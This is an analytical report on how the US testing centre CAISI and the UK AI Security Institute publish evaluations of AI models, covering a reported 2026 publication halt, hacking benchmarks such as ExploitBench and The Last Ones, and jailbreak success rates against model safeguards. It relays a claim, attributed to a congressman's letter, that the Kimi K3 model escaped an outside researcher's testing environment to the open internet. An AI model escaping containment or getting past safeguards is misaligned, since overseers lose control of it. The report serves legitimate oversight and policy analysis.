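A week later, on 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had directed CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story. The officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, wanted a pause while the government carried out the new order. They acted amid growing concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would continue to test models and work with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI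 was already doing.

Nobody has published the instruction itself, and the Journal relied on unnamed sources. Gizmodo and Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, repeat the Journal's reporting but don't independently confirm it. Still, the White House didn't deny the story when its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, spoke to the Journal. She said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

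Neither summary mentions an exception to the halt for Chinese models, and Senator Budd, a Republican, seems to have feared that it covered them. On 26 June he wrote to Cairncross and to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He praised the DeepSeek reports for helping businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms. All of CAISI's known full-length assessments since its renaming had been of Chinese models, so a halt that exempted those would have removed little of what the public had been getting.

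Meanwhile, the government was treating one American company harshly. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. According to a letter that five Democratic members of the U.S. Senate (2026) later sent to the administration, the department let selected partners back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Officials at first kept their security concern secret, but later described it as a narrow jailbreak, meaning one that works only in a limited set of cases.

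CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its technical abilities. According to Transformer, this had little influence on the decision, which came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

### The assessment of Kimi K3

CAISI was publishing again less than six weeks after the Journal's story. It released its report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 17 July and a joint assessment with UK AISI of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 23 July. NIST also wrote about GLM-5.3, which Z.ai put on sale in August. CAISI therefore can't have stopped publishing completely in June, although the Associated Press was right in November that it had stopped.

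UK AISI and CAISI tested only Kimi K3's skill at cyberattacks. Their main test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It has 41 tasks, each built around a real security flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model is told what the flaw is and must turn it into a working attack. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running code of its choice on the target, which amounts to taking over the machine.

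In the other test, The Last Ones, the model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The institutes rounded the ExploitBench scores in their text, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives them to one decimal place.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models, average |
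|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in takeover | not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts. The two most reliable closed models that the institutes had tested before did so six and seven times out of ten. With only ten attempts, one success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also had no defenders, and its builders had deliberately left a way through, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* also points out. The institutes estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, which made that estimate less precise than those for the other models.

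The table shows a difference in ability. The institutes tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, as in CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal who can't switch off an American model's safeguards may therefore get more help from the weaker Chinese model.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July, so the public couldn't download them on the day of the report. UK AISI wrote that month in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it would test the model on its usual basis once the weights were out. The testers therefore almost certainly used a hosted version, most likely Moonshot's own paid service. They don't describe the arrangement, except to blame the "specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" for the small number of tests. They may have limited the tests because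 sending questions to a developer's servers reveals them to the developer, which is a bigger problem for private benchmarks than for public ones.

If the testers bought access like any other customer, they still tested Kimi K3 without Moonshot's consent, even though the model was at the time as closed as GPT-5.5. Moonshot could have refused their queries or closed their account, but probably no one asked its permission to publish.

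The institutes name Kimi K3 throughout and published their results a week after its launch, but their text doesn't name the American models behind the averages. Six days earlier, CAISI had named Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in its report on GLM-5.2. The assessment doesn't explain the change. The institutes may have used averages just to keep a short preliminary report simple. The developers that supplied versions without safeguards may also have asked for anonymity, or officials may have wanted to publish less detail about what American models can do.

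On 13 August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, quoted the finding about Kimi K3's safeguards in a letter to Lutnick. He added that the model had since escaped from an outside researcher's testing environment and reached the open internet. He criticized the administration, arguing that CAISI needed a permanent director given how strong Chinese models were.

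Citing press reports, Khanna, a Democrat, also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in its latest evaluations of Chinese models. This was the only subject on which the Republican White House had expressly asked CAISI to publish, as part of its plan to expose Chinese models. If officials had mainly wanted those models criticised, they would hardly have dropped the political tests, which had given them some of their easiest headlines.

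### Congress's questions and the unpublished framework

The 60 days set by the June order ended at the beginning of August. On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework was complete, but the White House wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through it with industry staff, including some from the chipmaker Nvidia. Axios reported that the meetings also touched on open-source models but gave no details.

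Smaller developers had a particular reason to object. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported critics' warnings that Washington might be quietly deciding who got a head start in the AI race. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret a month later. Protect Democracy sued for documents and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the National Cyber Director's office then declined to produce key papers, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

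The president had ordered classification only for the benchmarking. He did not tell officials whether to publish the framework, so keeping it private was their choice. The framework is supposed to contain the rules on confidentiality and nondisclosure. Without access to those rules, outsiders can't look up whether a developer or the government is keeping a result secret.

The five Democratic senators wrote on 3 August to ask what standards the administration used when it restricted a model, and which agencies, including CAISI, took part in the decision. Khanna asked Lutnick for the specific justification for blocking CAISI's reports, for removing documentation of the testing agreements and for the loss of two directors. He requested a response by 1 September. Fall, the second of those directors, left in July after three months. SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three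 months* describes his departure as a resignation, while Khanna cites press reports that the White House forced him out. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been CAISI's acting director since then.

In October Reuters reported that CAISI officials would move to the White House. A more cautious Associated Press story, carried by ABC News on 8 November, cited two unnamed former officials who said the White House had asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics feared that the White House might alter or tone down findings in deference to the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The White House didn't answer specific questions about CAISI.

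Under an informal arrangement of this kind, the centre officially remains in the Commerce Department, and there may be few documents for Congress or a court to demand. Nobody has reported a case in which the White House changed a finding.

### Protection, security or disorder

Critics fear that the administration wants to shield American companies from embarrassment. The 2025 instructions fit this reading to some extent, and so do CAISI's July 2026 reports, which named the Chinese models and at least once left the American ones anonymous. The known reports from after the halt are about Chinese models, but this is weaker evidence because CAISI's reports from before the halt were too.

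The administration's treatment of Anthropic is hard to reconcile with a general wish to protect American firms. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, the White House reportedly removed a director partly because of his ties to Anthropic, and the Commerce Department effectively shut down the company's two best models. OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 after talks with officials. The five senators worried that sudden restrictions would drive customers to Chinese models, and noted that the stock price of one Chinese lab, already under American trade restrictions, roughly doubled after the June order.

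If officials were instead protecting the companies they like, they could easily have justified the June order by publishing CAISI's findings against Anthropic, but they kept the findings secret. OpenAI had also called for a stronger CAISI just before the halt. A company can want a well-funded tester without wanting published results, but the halt seems unlikely to be a favour OpenAI had sought.

The security explanation fits the timing better. The halt came a week after an order to classify tests of hacking ability, and two months after a model appeared that frightened Anthropic itself. Cairncross, whose job is cybersecurity, helped impose the halt. An official worried about security would hold back detailed reports on the most capable models and be less concerned about publishing reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which are weaker. Because the strongest models are American, such a policy could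 look like favouritism even if its motive were security.

But the July reports are an odd result for a security policy. In the Kimi K3 report, the institutes disclosed that leading American models without their safeguards took over the target in about half of the tasks. They also disclosed that a model due for free download within days would attempt attacks and had once completed one against a whole simulated company. That information seems more useful to an attacker than a score for a closed model that its developer can monitor and switch off. The institutes presumably published it because it is also useful to defenders. Security worries also don't readily explain why CAISI dropped results on Chinese propaganda, or why the Commerce Department deleted a web page about agreements it had just announced.

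Ordinary disorder explains these loose ends better than political direction does. CAISI had three heads between April and July. The government imposed export controls on Anthropic with immediate effect and abandoned them after 18 days. Frazier (2026), in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, called the administration's approach to AI-related cyber risks "whipsaw". The choice of agencies for the classified tests also looks hasty, because CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials, as the Brennan Center pointed out, and CAISI already had people who knew how to test models.

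In a government this disorderly, a report may appear after a halt because an official granted an exception, the pause had lapsed or nobody had told the right person. UK AISI's part in the Kimi K3 assessment may have helped get it published, since the British could have published their half alone. But disorder can't explain everything, because Cairncross and others reportedly gave a specific instruction, and a pause of weeks had turned into silence by November.

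The most likely explanation is a combination of security concerns and a struggle over who should do the testing, and the confusion of that summer made the outcome uneven. There is weaker evidence that officials meant to protect American companies as a group. The companies may still have benefited, because readers learn no more about CAISI's opinion of American models under a security policy than under a protective one.

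### What terms of access leave unexplained

The halt doesn't fit the structural explanation. The reported instruction came from government officials, and nobody has reported that a developer asked for it. As far as the news reports show, it also applied to tests that CAISI could run on downloaded weights. CAISI's staff can't ignore a superior's instruction just because the MIT licence on a DeepSeek model gives CAISI the legal right to publish its results. The formula for weighing the value of later access doesn't help explain the halt, because the tester didn't make the decision.

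The June halt can't explain everything either, because CAISI had already left most of its evaluations unpublished by early May 2026. For that earlier period, the political explanation has to rely on the 2025 documents, in which officials asked for one kind of report without forbidding the other. Confidentiality and fear of losing access remain plausible reasons why CAISI didn't publish more before June.

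The two explanations are also hard to separate because officials helped set the terms of access. President Trump stated in the June order that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised mandatory licensing or approval of new models, so developers could still refuse access. He also made nondisclosure requirements part of the framework's design. If the NSA examines an unreleased model under those rules and says nothing, it may be keeping a promise that the government had already decided to make to the developer.

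The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before the House, would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, according to Transformer. The law would make it harder for a later administration to abolish the centre, but CAISI's superiors could still withhold a report unless Congress also required publication.

For now, CAISI may need permission from both the developer and the White House to publish a report on an unreleased American model. If the developer of the invented model Juniper didn't find the model's 31 completed hacking tasks embarrassing, it could release CAISI from all its confidentiality promises, but CAISI would still have to ask the White House.

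## Separating a model's nationality from how testers reach it

CAISI has reported frankly on Chinese models that it downloaded but has said little about American models that it tested under agreements. The two groups differ both in nationality and in how CAISI got access to them, so comparing them can't show which of these explains the difference in reporting.

Suppose a tester's candour rises by *n* points if a model is Chinese and by *r* points if the tester can download it. The gap in candour between a report on a downloaded Chinese model and one on an American model tested under an agreement is then *n* + *r*. If that gap is 10 points, *n* could be 10 and *r* zero, or the other way round, or each could be 5. More reports of the same two kinds would measure the sum better but would not separate *n* from *r*. A report on a downloaded American model would separate them, because its candour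 would differ from that of a report on DeepSeek's model only by *n*.

Testers can reach a model by downloading its weights, paying for access that anyone can buy, or signing a testing agreement before release. These three routes and two nationalities make six combinations. For each combination, the table shows what each explanation predicts and what CAISI had published by early December 2026.

| Model and route | Prediction if access decides | Prediction if politics decides | CAISI's record |
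|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, downloaded | Frank reports | Frank and critical reports | Five reports |
| Chinese, paid access | Frank reports, perhaps with fewer tests | Frank and critical reports | One report, on Kimi K3; none on Qwen Max |
| Chinese, testing agreement | Little or nothing | Critical reports | No known agreement |
| American, downloaded | Frank reports | Gentle reports or none | No full report; scores for gpt-oss and a trial run with Llama |
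| American, paid access | Frank reports, unless CAISI fears for its later access | Gentle reports or none | No full report; many scores for comparison |
| American, testing agreement | Little or nothing | Little or nothing | Two full reports, both from 2024 |

Explanations based on nationality and on access make the same predictions about the two cases people usually compare, downloaded Chinese models and American models tested under agreements. Their predictions differ most for Chinese models tested under agreements, but no Chinese developer is known to have signed one with CAISI. The explanations can therefore only be told apart by looking at American models that anyone can download or buy.

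How freely CAISI writes about American models that anyone can buy can also help distinguish between the two mechanisms in the structural explanation, confidentiality and fear of losing access. If only confidentiality keeps CAISI quiet, it should write freely about these models. If it fears losing access to a developer's next model, it should be careful about what it writes on any of that developer's products, including those it bought.

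### Eight reports in two years

NIST's list of CAISI's publications and a slightly older copy of it together include seven reports on the abilities of particular models. The evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking makes eight. Six are about Chinese models: the DeepSeek report of September 2025 and the reports on Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The other two, both by US AISI and UK AISI, are *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. CAISI published the GLM-5.3 report on 17 September 2026, according to Anthropic's analysis *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

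(CAISI has also published general guidance, and still does. The newest entry is a draft on measuring how much AI helps people with a task, open for comment until February 2027. The count leaves out guidance, and short notices such as the one about ChatGPT Agent.)

All six reports since the centre's renaming in June 2025 are therefore about Chinese models. How strongly this suggests political selection depends on which models were candidates. If CAISI picked at random from a pool that was half American, the chance of six Chinese models in a row would be 1 in 64. If it wanted to report on whichever open-weight model was best at the time, and four in five of those were Chinese, the chance would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%. CAISI did judge that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and it gave GLM-5.3 a similar rating for hacking.

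Sorting the six models by access route takes some judgement. CAISI downloaded at least four of them, and probably GLM-5.3 too, because Z.ai had published its weights before the report came out. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, before its weights were public, so it belongs with the models that anyone could pay to use. TechInformed reported that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence.

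Anyone can download an open-weight model, including a competitor. Fasano and colleagues tested GLM-5.3 and found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that comparison. Z.ai would have trouble publishing a similar study of an unreleased Claude model.

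### Two full reports under testing agreements

In the two reports from 2024, CAISI wrote frankly about American models that it had accessed through testing agreements, which contradicts the simplest version of each explanation.

The first concerned an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the two institutes were then called, tested the model for a limited period before its release and published their full technical report four weeks after it. Each institute ran its own tests, first on practice tasks to find faults in the set-up and then on the full set of tasks. They named the competing models they used for comparison, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

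The tests covered skill in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, as well as the model's safeguards. The safeguards did badly against an attack that UK AISI had developed for the previous Sonnet and reused without changes. The new model complied with 77.8% of harmful requests from a public test set on the first try, and with 97.8% within five tries. Another simple attack, used when the model was working as an agent, raised compliance from 12.9% to 84.4%.

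CAISI tried four attacks and had another language model grade how helpful the answers were, from 1 to 5. Without an attack, 98% of answers got the lowest grade, but with each attack at least half got a 4 or 5. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting answers to malicious questions, though it added that other companies' models had the same weakness.

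NIST reported the same kind of failure in its headline findings about DeepSeek a year later, when R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests under attack. The attacks and questions were different, so the figures can't be used to rank the models. But a government report published in November 2024 had already shown that known attacks worked most of the time on an American model then on sale.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published their report on OpenAI's o1 in the same month the model came out. They used much the same design but did not test safeguards, explaining that their version lacked some of the protections planned for the public one, which would have made such a test less useful. Their version also had trouble calling software tools and formatting its answers, so the testers adapted their own software to help it recover from errors.

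The table gives the main results of both reports. In each case the comparison is with the best other model that the institute tested.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison | o1 | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench hacking tasks, ten tries (CAISI) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, technical non-expert level, ten tries (UK AISI) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, apprentice level, ten tries (UK AISI) | 36% | 29% | 46% or 36% | 46% |
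| Improving machine-learning models (CAISI) | 57% | 46% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK AISI) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK AISI) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

On Cybench, o1 solved every task that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography tasks that none of them solved. It did worse than Anthropic's model in software engineering and on the easier British hacking tasks. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA reviewed transcripts of the American hacking tests, and their involvement did not stop publication.

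The o1 report also has a mistake that suggests haste. UK AISI gave o1's score on the apprentice tasks as 46% in the summary but 36% in the detailed results. It counted 13 such tasks, and no whole number of tasks out of 13 rounds to 36%.

In biology, CAISI used a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work. Without software tools, both models generally did worse than human experts, except at reading tables. With tools, Claude slightly outperformed the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. o1 matched the experts on planning how to copy genes when the testers took its most frequent answer over 20 tries. UK AISI withheld its biology findings from both reports without giving a reason. Both institutes also left out the details of the attacks they used in the safeguard tests.

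These omissions are sensible because they protect dangerous details and leave the main result public. The two reports are otherwise candid. They name the models, give numbers and methods, include unfavourable findings, and came out quickly under the institutes' own names. Outsiders drew critical conclusions from them. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, a commentary from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, called Claude's results "significant shortcomings" in both biology and safeguards.

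In each report, the institutes wrote that they had shared their initial findings with the model's developer before its release, but they did not mention whether the developer saw a draft, asked for cuts or had to approve publication. Anthropic clearly cooperated closely, because CAISI graded answers with a version of Claude that never refuses and isn't available to the public. These facts don't show how much control Anthropic had over the text, if any.

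The institutes were also more cautious about comparisons than the Commerce Department was a year later. They warned that their figures "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities", partly because they had tuned their software for Claude. A developer may accept criticism more easily in a report with such warnings than in a press release that declares a winner.

### What changed between 2024 and 2026

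After December 2024, CAISI published no more full reports on American models that it had tested under an agreement. Neither the models' nationality nor the existence of an agreement can explain this, because both were the same before and after. Several other things did change, and one or more of them must explain it.

President Trump took office in January 2025 and put other officials in charge. CAISI and the two companies renegotiated their agreements sometime before May 2026, perhaps with stricter rules on publication. The centre's mission moved from safety towards national security and competition with China. The models became much better at hacking, which made detailed results more sensitive. The companies also had more to lose as their revenue grew.

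The 2024 reports weaken both explanations but do not rule out either. An access agreement alone did not prevent publication, so access can be the explanation only if the terms or the developers' attitude later became stricter. A political explanation has to identify particular officials, because the American government was willing to criticise American models under President Biden.

Publishing a critical report doesn't always end a tester's access. Anthropic let CAISI test its safeguards again in 2025, after CAISI had published a report on how easily they failed. Anthropic may still have asked for different terms.

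### American models that anyone can download

CAISI could report on an American open-weight model as it did on DeepSeek's, since neither the licence nor the developer would be more of an obstacle. But NIST's list has no full report on Meta's Llama, Nvidia's Nemotron or OpenAI's gpt-oss models.

CAISI came closest to a public assessment of an American open-weight model's dangers when it tested Llama 3.1 405B in October and November 2024 with UK AISI and Singapore's AI safety institute. NIST published an account of the exercise, but the three institutes wanted to learn how to test a model together and weren't looking for dangers. They ran benchmarks for school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in 14 languages, knowing that the first two were probably too easy to tell good models apart.

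The DeepSeek report identifies gpt-oss by name in many of its scores, and they aren't flattering. DeepSeek's V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight tests that CAISI later reprinted. An office determined to protect American models would have left out gpt-oss, or at least some of those tests.

Even a full report on gpt-oss would have been an imperfect test of the structural explanation, because although OpenAI couldn't take back the weights, it could have given CAISI less access to its next closed model. Meta and Nvidia are better test cases because neither has announced a testing agreement with CAISI, so neither has much access to withdraw. If access were all that mattered, CAISI should have been as free to criticise Llama 4 or Nemotron as it was to criticise DeepSeek V3.1.

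CAISI may have published no reports on American open-weight models such as Llama because it had no reason to. A small office will spend its time on the models that matter most, and by 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese. This explanation is weaker for 2025, when Llama models had many users and NIST cited DeepSeek's growing popularity as one reason to worry about its flaws. The White House asked in writing for reports on Chinese models alone, which explains the lack of Llama reports more directly. Their absence is therefore some evidence for the political explanation. It suggests that officials directed CAISI's attention towards China, but not necessarily that they forbade it to criticise Llama.

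### Chinese models without public weights

Alibaba's largest Qwen models, sold as Qwen Max, don't fit the usual pattern because they are Chinese but closed. The political explanation predicts critical reports about them, and so does the structural one, because CAISI could buy access and has no relationship with Alibaba to protect. However, NIST's list includes no such reports.

CAISI published no report in that case, even though one was expected under both explanations. Empty rows are therefore weak evidence, including the one for Nemotron, especially since most models never get a report.

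CAISI also faces a practical obstacle to testing Qwen Max, because Alibaba could read any private questions CAISI sent to its servers. The same problem may explain why UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their tests on Kimi K3 before its weights came out.

How testers reach a model therefore matters for Chinese models too, though for a different reason from the one in the structural explanation. Moonshot had no confidentiality agreement to enforce and little prospect of influencing the text, but its control of the servers may have affected how much the testers could measure.

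### American closed models already on sale

Anyone can buy access to a released closed model, but whether a tester may publish the results depends on the contract that comes with the account.

Some software companies, including Oracle in its database licences, bar customers from disclosing benchmark results without permission. People in the industry call this a DeWitt clause, after a computer scientist whose tests in the early 1980s made Oracle's product look slow. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms had no such general ban in 2025, and OpenAI's publication policy expressly welcomed research papers about its models. Both companies' terms did forbid customers to reverse-engineer the service or use its answers to build competing models, but CAISI doesn't need to do either.

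Testing safeguards is more difficult. OpenAI's terms barred users from bypassing its protective measures, and Anthropic's usage policy banned jailbreaking without prior authorisation. A tester who buys an ordinary account and spends a week trying to extract instructions for an attack looks like a criminal, and the company may close the account before the test is finished. Testing a closed model without the company's consent therefore works well for measuring its ability at harmless tasks but poorly for measuring how well it resists misuse.

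Cloud companies add their own conditions when they resell a model. Amazon's standard terms allow customers to publish benchmark results if they include everything needed to repeat the test and let Amazon test their products in return. CAISI and UK AISI's o1 report identifies one of the Claude models by its name on Bedrock, Amazon's service for AI models. NIST has no rival product for Amazon to test, but the requirement to make the test repeatable would be hard to meet with a private benchmark such as PortBench. Federal agencies often negotiate their own terms, so these conditions may not apply to CAISI.

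None of this would stop CAISI from publishing a full report on how well the public version of GPT-5.5 writes software or answers science questions. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI published nine benchmark scores for GPT-5.5, including 71% on a set of difficult hacking challenges. It could have published the same scores in a report on OpenAI's model.

CAISI once made a closed American model on sale the main subject of a test. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it published a technical post called *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Its staff and British testers had attacked an agent based on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and new attacks raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. CAISI wrote the post to show how to improve such tests, not to assess Claude, but it still published the unfavourable figure and named the model.

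The lack of similar work since then could be due to fear of annoying a developer or to the instructions to concentrate on China. CAISI may also think that outsiders test models on public sale well enough. A secrecy clause is a poor explanation, at least where CAISI tests the product that everyone can buy. CAISI does depend on the developer for access to versions that nobody else can get, and that access is its special contribution.

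CAISI has a newer arrangement with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government. Under their memorandum, CAISI is to support evaluations when agencies choose AI products. This might lead to more testing of American products without more publication, because a buyer can learn what it needs from a private report.

### Named and unnamed comparison models

The public learns most about CAISI's view of American AI from the comparison models. CAISI named them in September 2025, in May 2026 and in the GLM-5.2 report of 17 July 2026. Six days after that report, UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with the "most cyber-capable" American models without naming any.

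One of the comparison models in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report was Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was never on general sale. With its system-level safeguards off, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, against 40.7% for GPT-5.5, 38.1% for Opus 4.8 and 21.4% for GLM-5.2. CAISI could only have got the Mythos Preview score with special access, so as late as July 2026 such access did not rule out publishing a named result.

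Comparing the two documents also gives a clue to which models were unnamed. The three named American models average 45.3% on ExploitBench, while the unnamed ones average 76.2%. The set-up differed somewhat between the two rounds, but the score of GLM-5.2, which was tested in both, rose only from 21.4% to 24.4%. A better set-up might help strong models more than weak ones, but it seems unlikely to account for a gap of 31 points. The unnamed group therefore probably included newer and considerably more capable models than those CAISI had named the week before.

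If so, the developers had more reason to ask for anonymity, and officials had more reason to hold back detail. The access and security explanations predict the same thing in this case, so the published text isn't enough to tell them apart.

Political favouritism towards American companies explains the missing names less well. An official who wanted to promote those companies would have wanted to include the names, since the American models won by a wide margin. An official who wanted to spare the companies embarrassment might have preferred to omit the names, because the tests also showed how dangerous the models were without safeguards, but the same official had let the figure for Mythos Preview through six days earlier.

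UK AISI did not always withhold the names of American models. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes a passage from that same month in which UK AISI compared GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with Sonnet 4.5. The American models were released about seven months before the Chinese ones, which fits the idea that the testers were willing to name an American model once it was no longer the newest.

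One change in one short document is weak evidence. We would learn more from another report, whether it went back to naming the strongest American models or again left them unnamed.

### The tests nobody can see

By May 2026, NIST counted more than 40 completed evaluations, and CAISI had published five of its eight model reports, three on Chinese models and two on American ones (Claude and o1). If all five were among the 40, CAISI had published at most one evaluation in eight. If the 40 included only work with developers, only the two American reports would count, and the share would fall to about one in 20. If several of the 40 concerned the same model, the share of models with a published report would be higher.

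Comparing how CAISI treats different models requires knowing how many tests it ran in each row of the first table, which NIST hasn't disclosed. CAISI may have tested Qwen Max, Llama 4 and Nemotron without publishing the results. It may have examined a dozen Chinese models and published only the six reports with the most useful message. Or it may have published everything it had on Chinese models and almost nothing on American ones. The public record would be the same in all three cases, so it can't show how CAISI decides what to publish.

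There are also too few known cases to separate the effects of nationality and route from those of other factors that changed with them. The two reports on unreleased American models come from one administration and the six on Chinese models from the next. No Chinese model has a report from before 2025 for comparison. The models CAISI has tested also differ in ability, popularity and age, any of which could affect whether officials think a report is worth publishing.

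CAISI could fill much of this gap without disclosing any scores. After each model's release, it could list the evaluations it has completed, with the model's name, the test dates and how testers got access. Readers could then see whether the missing reports are mostly about American models or mostly about models covered by agreements. For a model already on sale, the list would reveal little that a competitor could use.

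## What the British institute publishes under similar voluntary access

Like CAISI, UK AISI depends on developers' goodwill to see unreleased models, and the ones it most wants to test come from the same American companies. But it answers to a different government, whose country has fewer leading developers to protect. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. UK AISI published much more about American models in 2026 than CAISI did, which suggests that voluntary access alone isn't enough to stop a tester from publishing.

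### Access and publication terms

The institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, set out its approach in February 2024, three months after it opened (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It traced its testing to the Bletchley Park summit and described itself as an independent evaluator and a "secondary check", but not a regulator. It would give developers feedback without guaranteeing that the feedback was accurate, and developers would decide whether to release a model.

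The institute aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information, and to keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests. That policy would allow it to publish nearly everything or nearly nothing. The UK government's earlier *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* had suggested more openness, referring to "publicly accountable evaluations". The institute doesn't appear to have published any rule on whether a developer may read a draft, ask for cuts or refuse consent, so outsiders know as little about its terms on this point as about CAISI's.

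The AI Security Institute's arrangements with individual companies are voluntary too. *Updates on AISI's work*, a running list of the institute's publications, describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations". The institute announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a collaboration with Microsoft on 5 May 2026, the same day CAISI announced its own agreement with Microsoft.

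Testers need time as well as access. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an October 2024 post from the AI Security Institute, says that automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting, while the deepest tests by human experts can take several weeks. A developer that hands over a model a week before launch can therefore limit the institute to shallow testing without refusing any request for access.

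In the same post, the institute gave several reasons for outside testing, some of which require more publicity than others. Checking a company's claims about its own model does the public little good unless people learn the result, but the institute can act as a "constructive partner" and help the company improve its safeguards privately.

### Named reports on American closed models

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the UK AI Security Institute published its findings within days, according to BeInCrypto's *Claude Mythos Cracks 73% of Expert Cyber Tasks*. The institute had tested the model before its release. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, covers two kinds of test. One is capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the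 time at the expert level, where no model had completed a task before April 2025.

The other test was The Last Ones, the simulated company network that the institutes later used on Kimi K3. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, averaged 16. UK AISI named eight comparison models from Anthropic and OpenAI and gave the number of runs and the token limit for each.

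The institute also reported that Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which represents industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office systems before reaching that equipment. Neither network had active defenders, so the institute drew no conclusion about whether the model could attack a well-defended one.

Its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed on 30 April, when the model was already on general sale (Willison, 2026). GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). It passed 71.4% of the time on expert tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Opus 4.7, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The earlier report gave Mythos Preview 73%, which would put it ahead of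 GPT-5.5, perhaps because the set of tasks had changed. UK AISI's experts had broken GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours.

On 13 May the institute published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview (date inferred from Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* now lists three completions of The Last Ones for GPT-5.5 instead of two, and does not explain the change.

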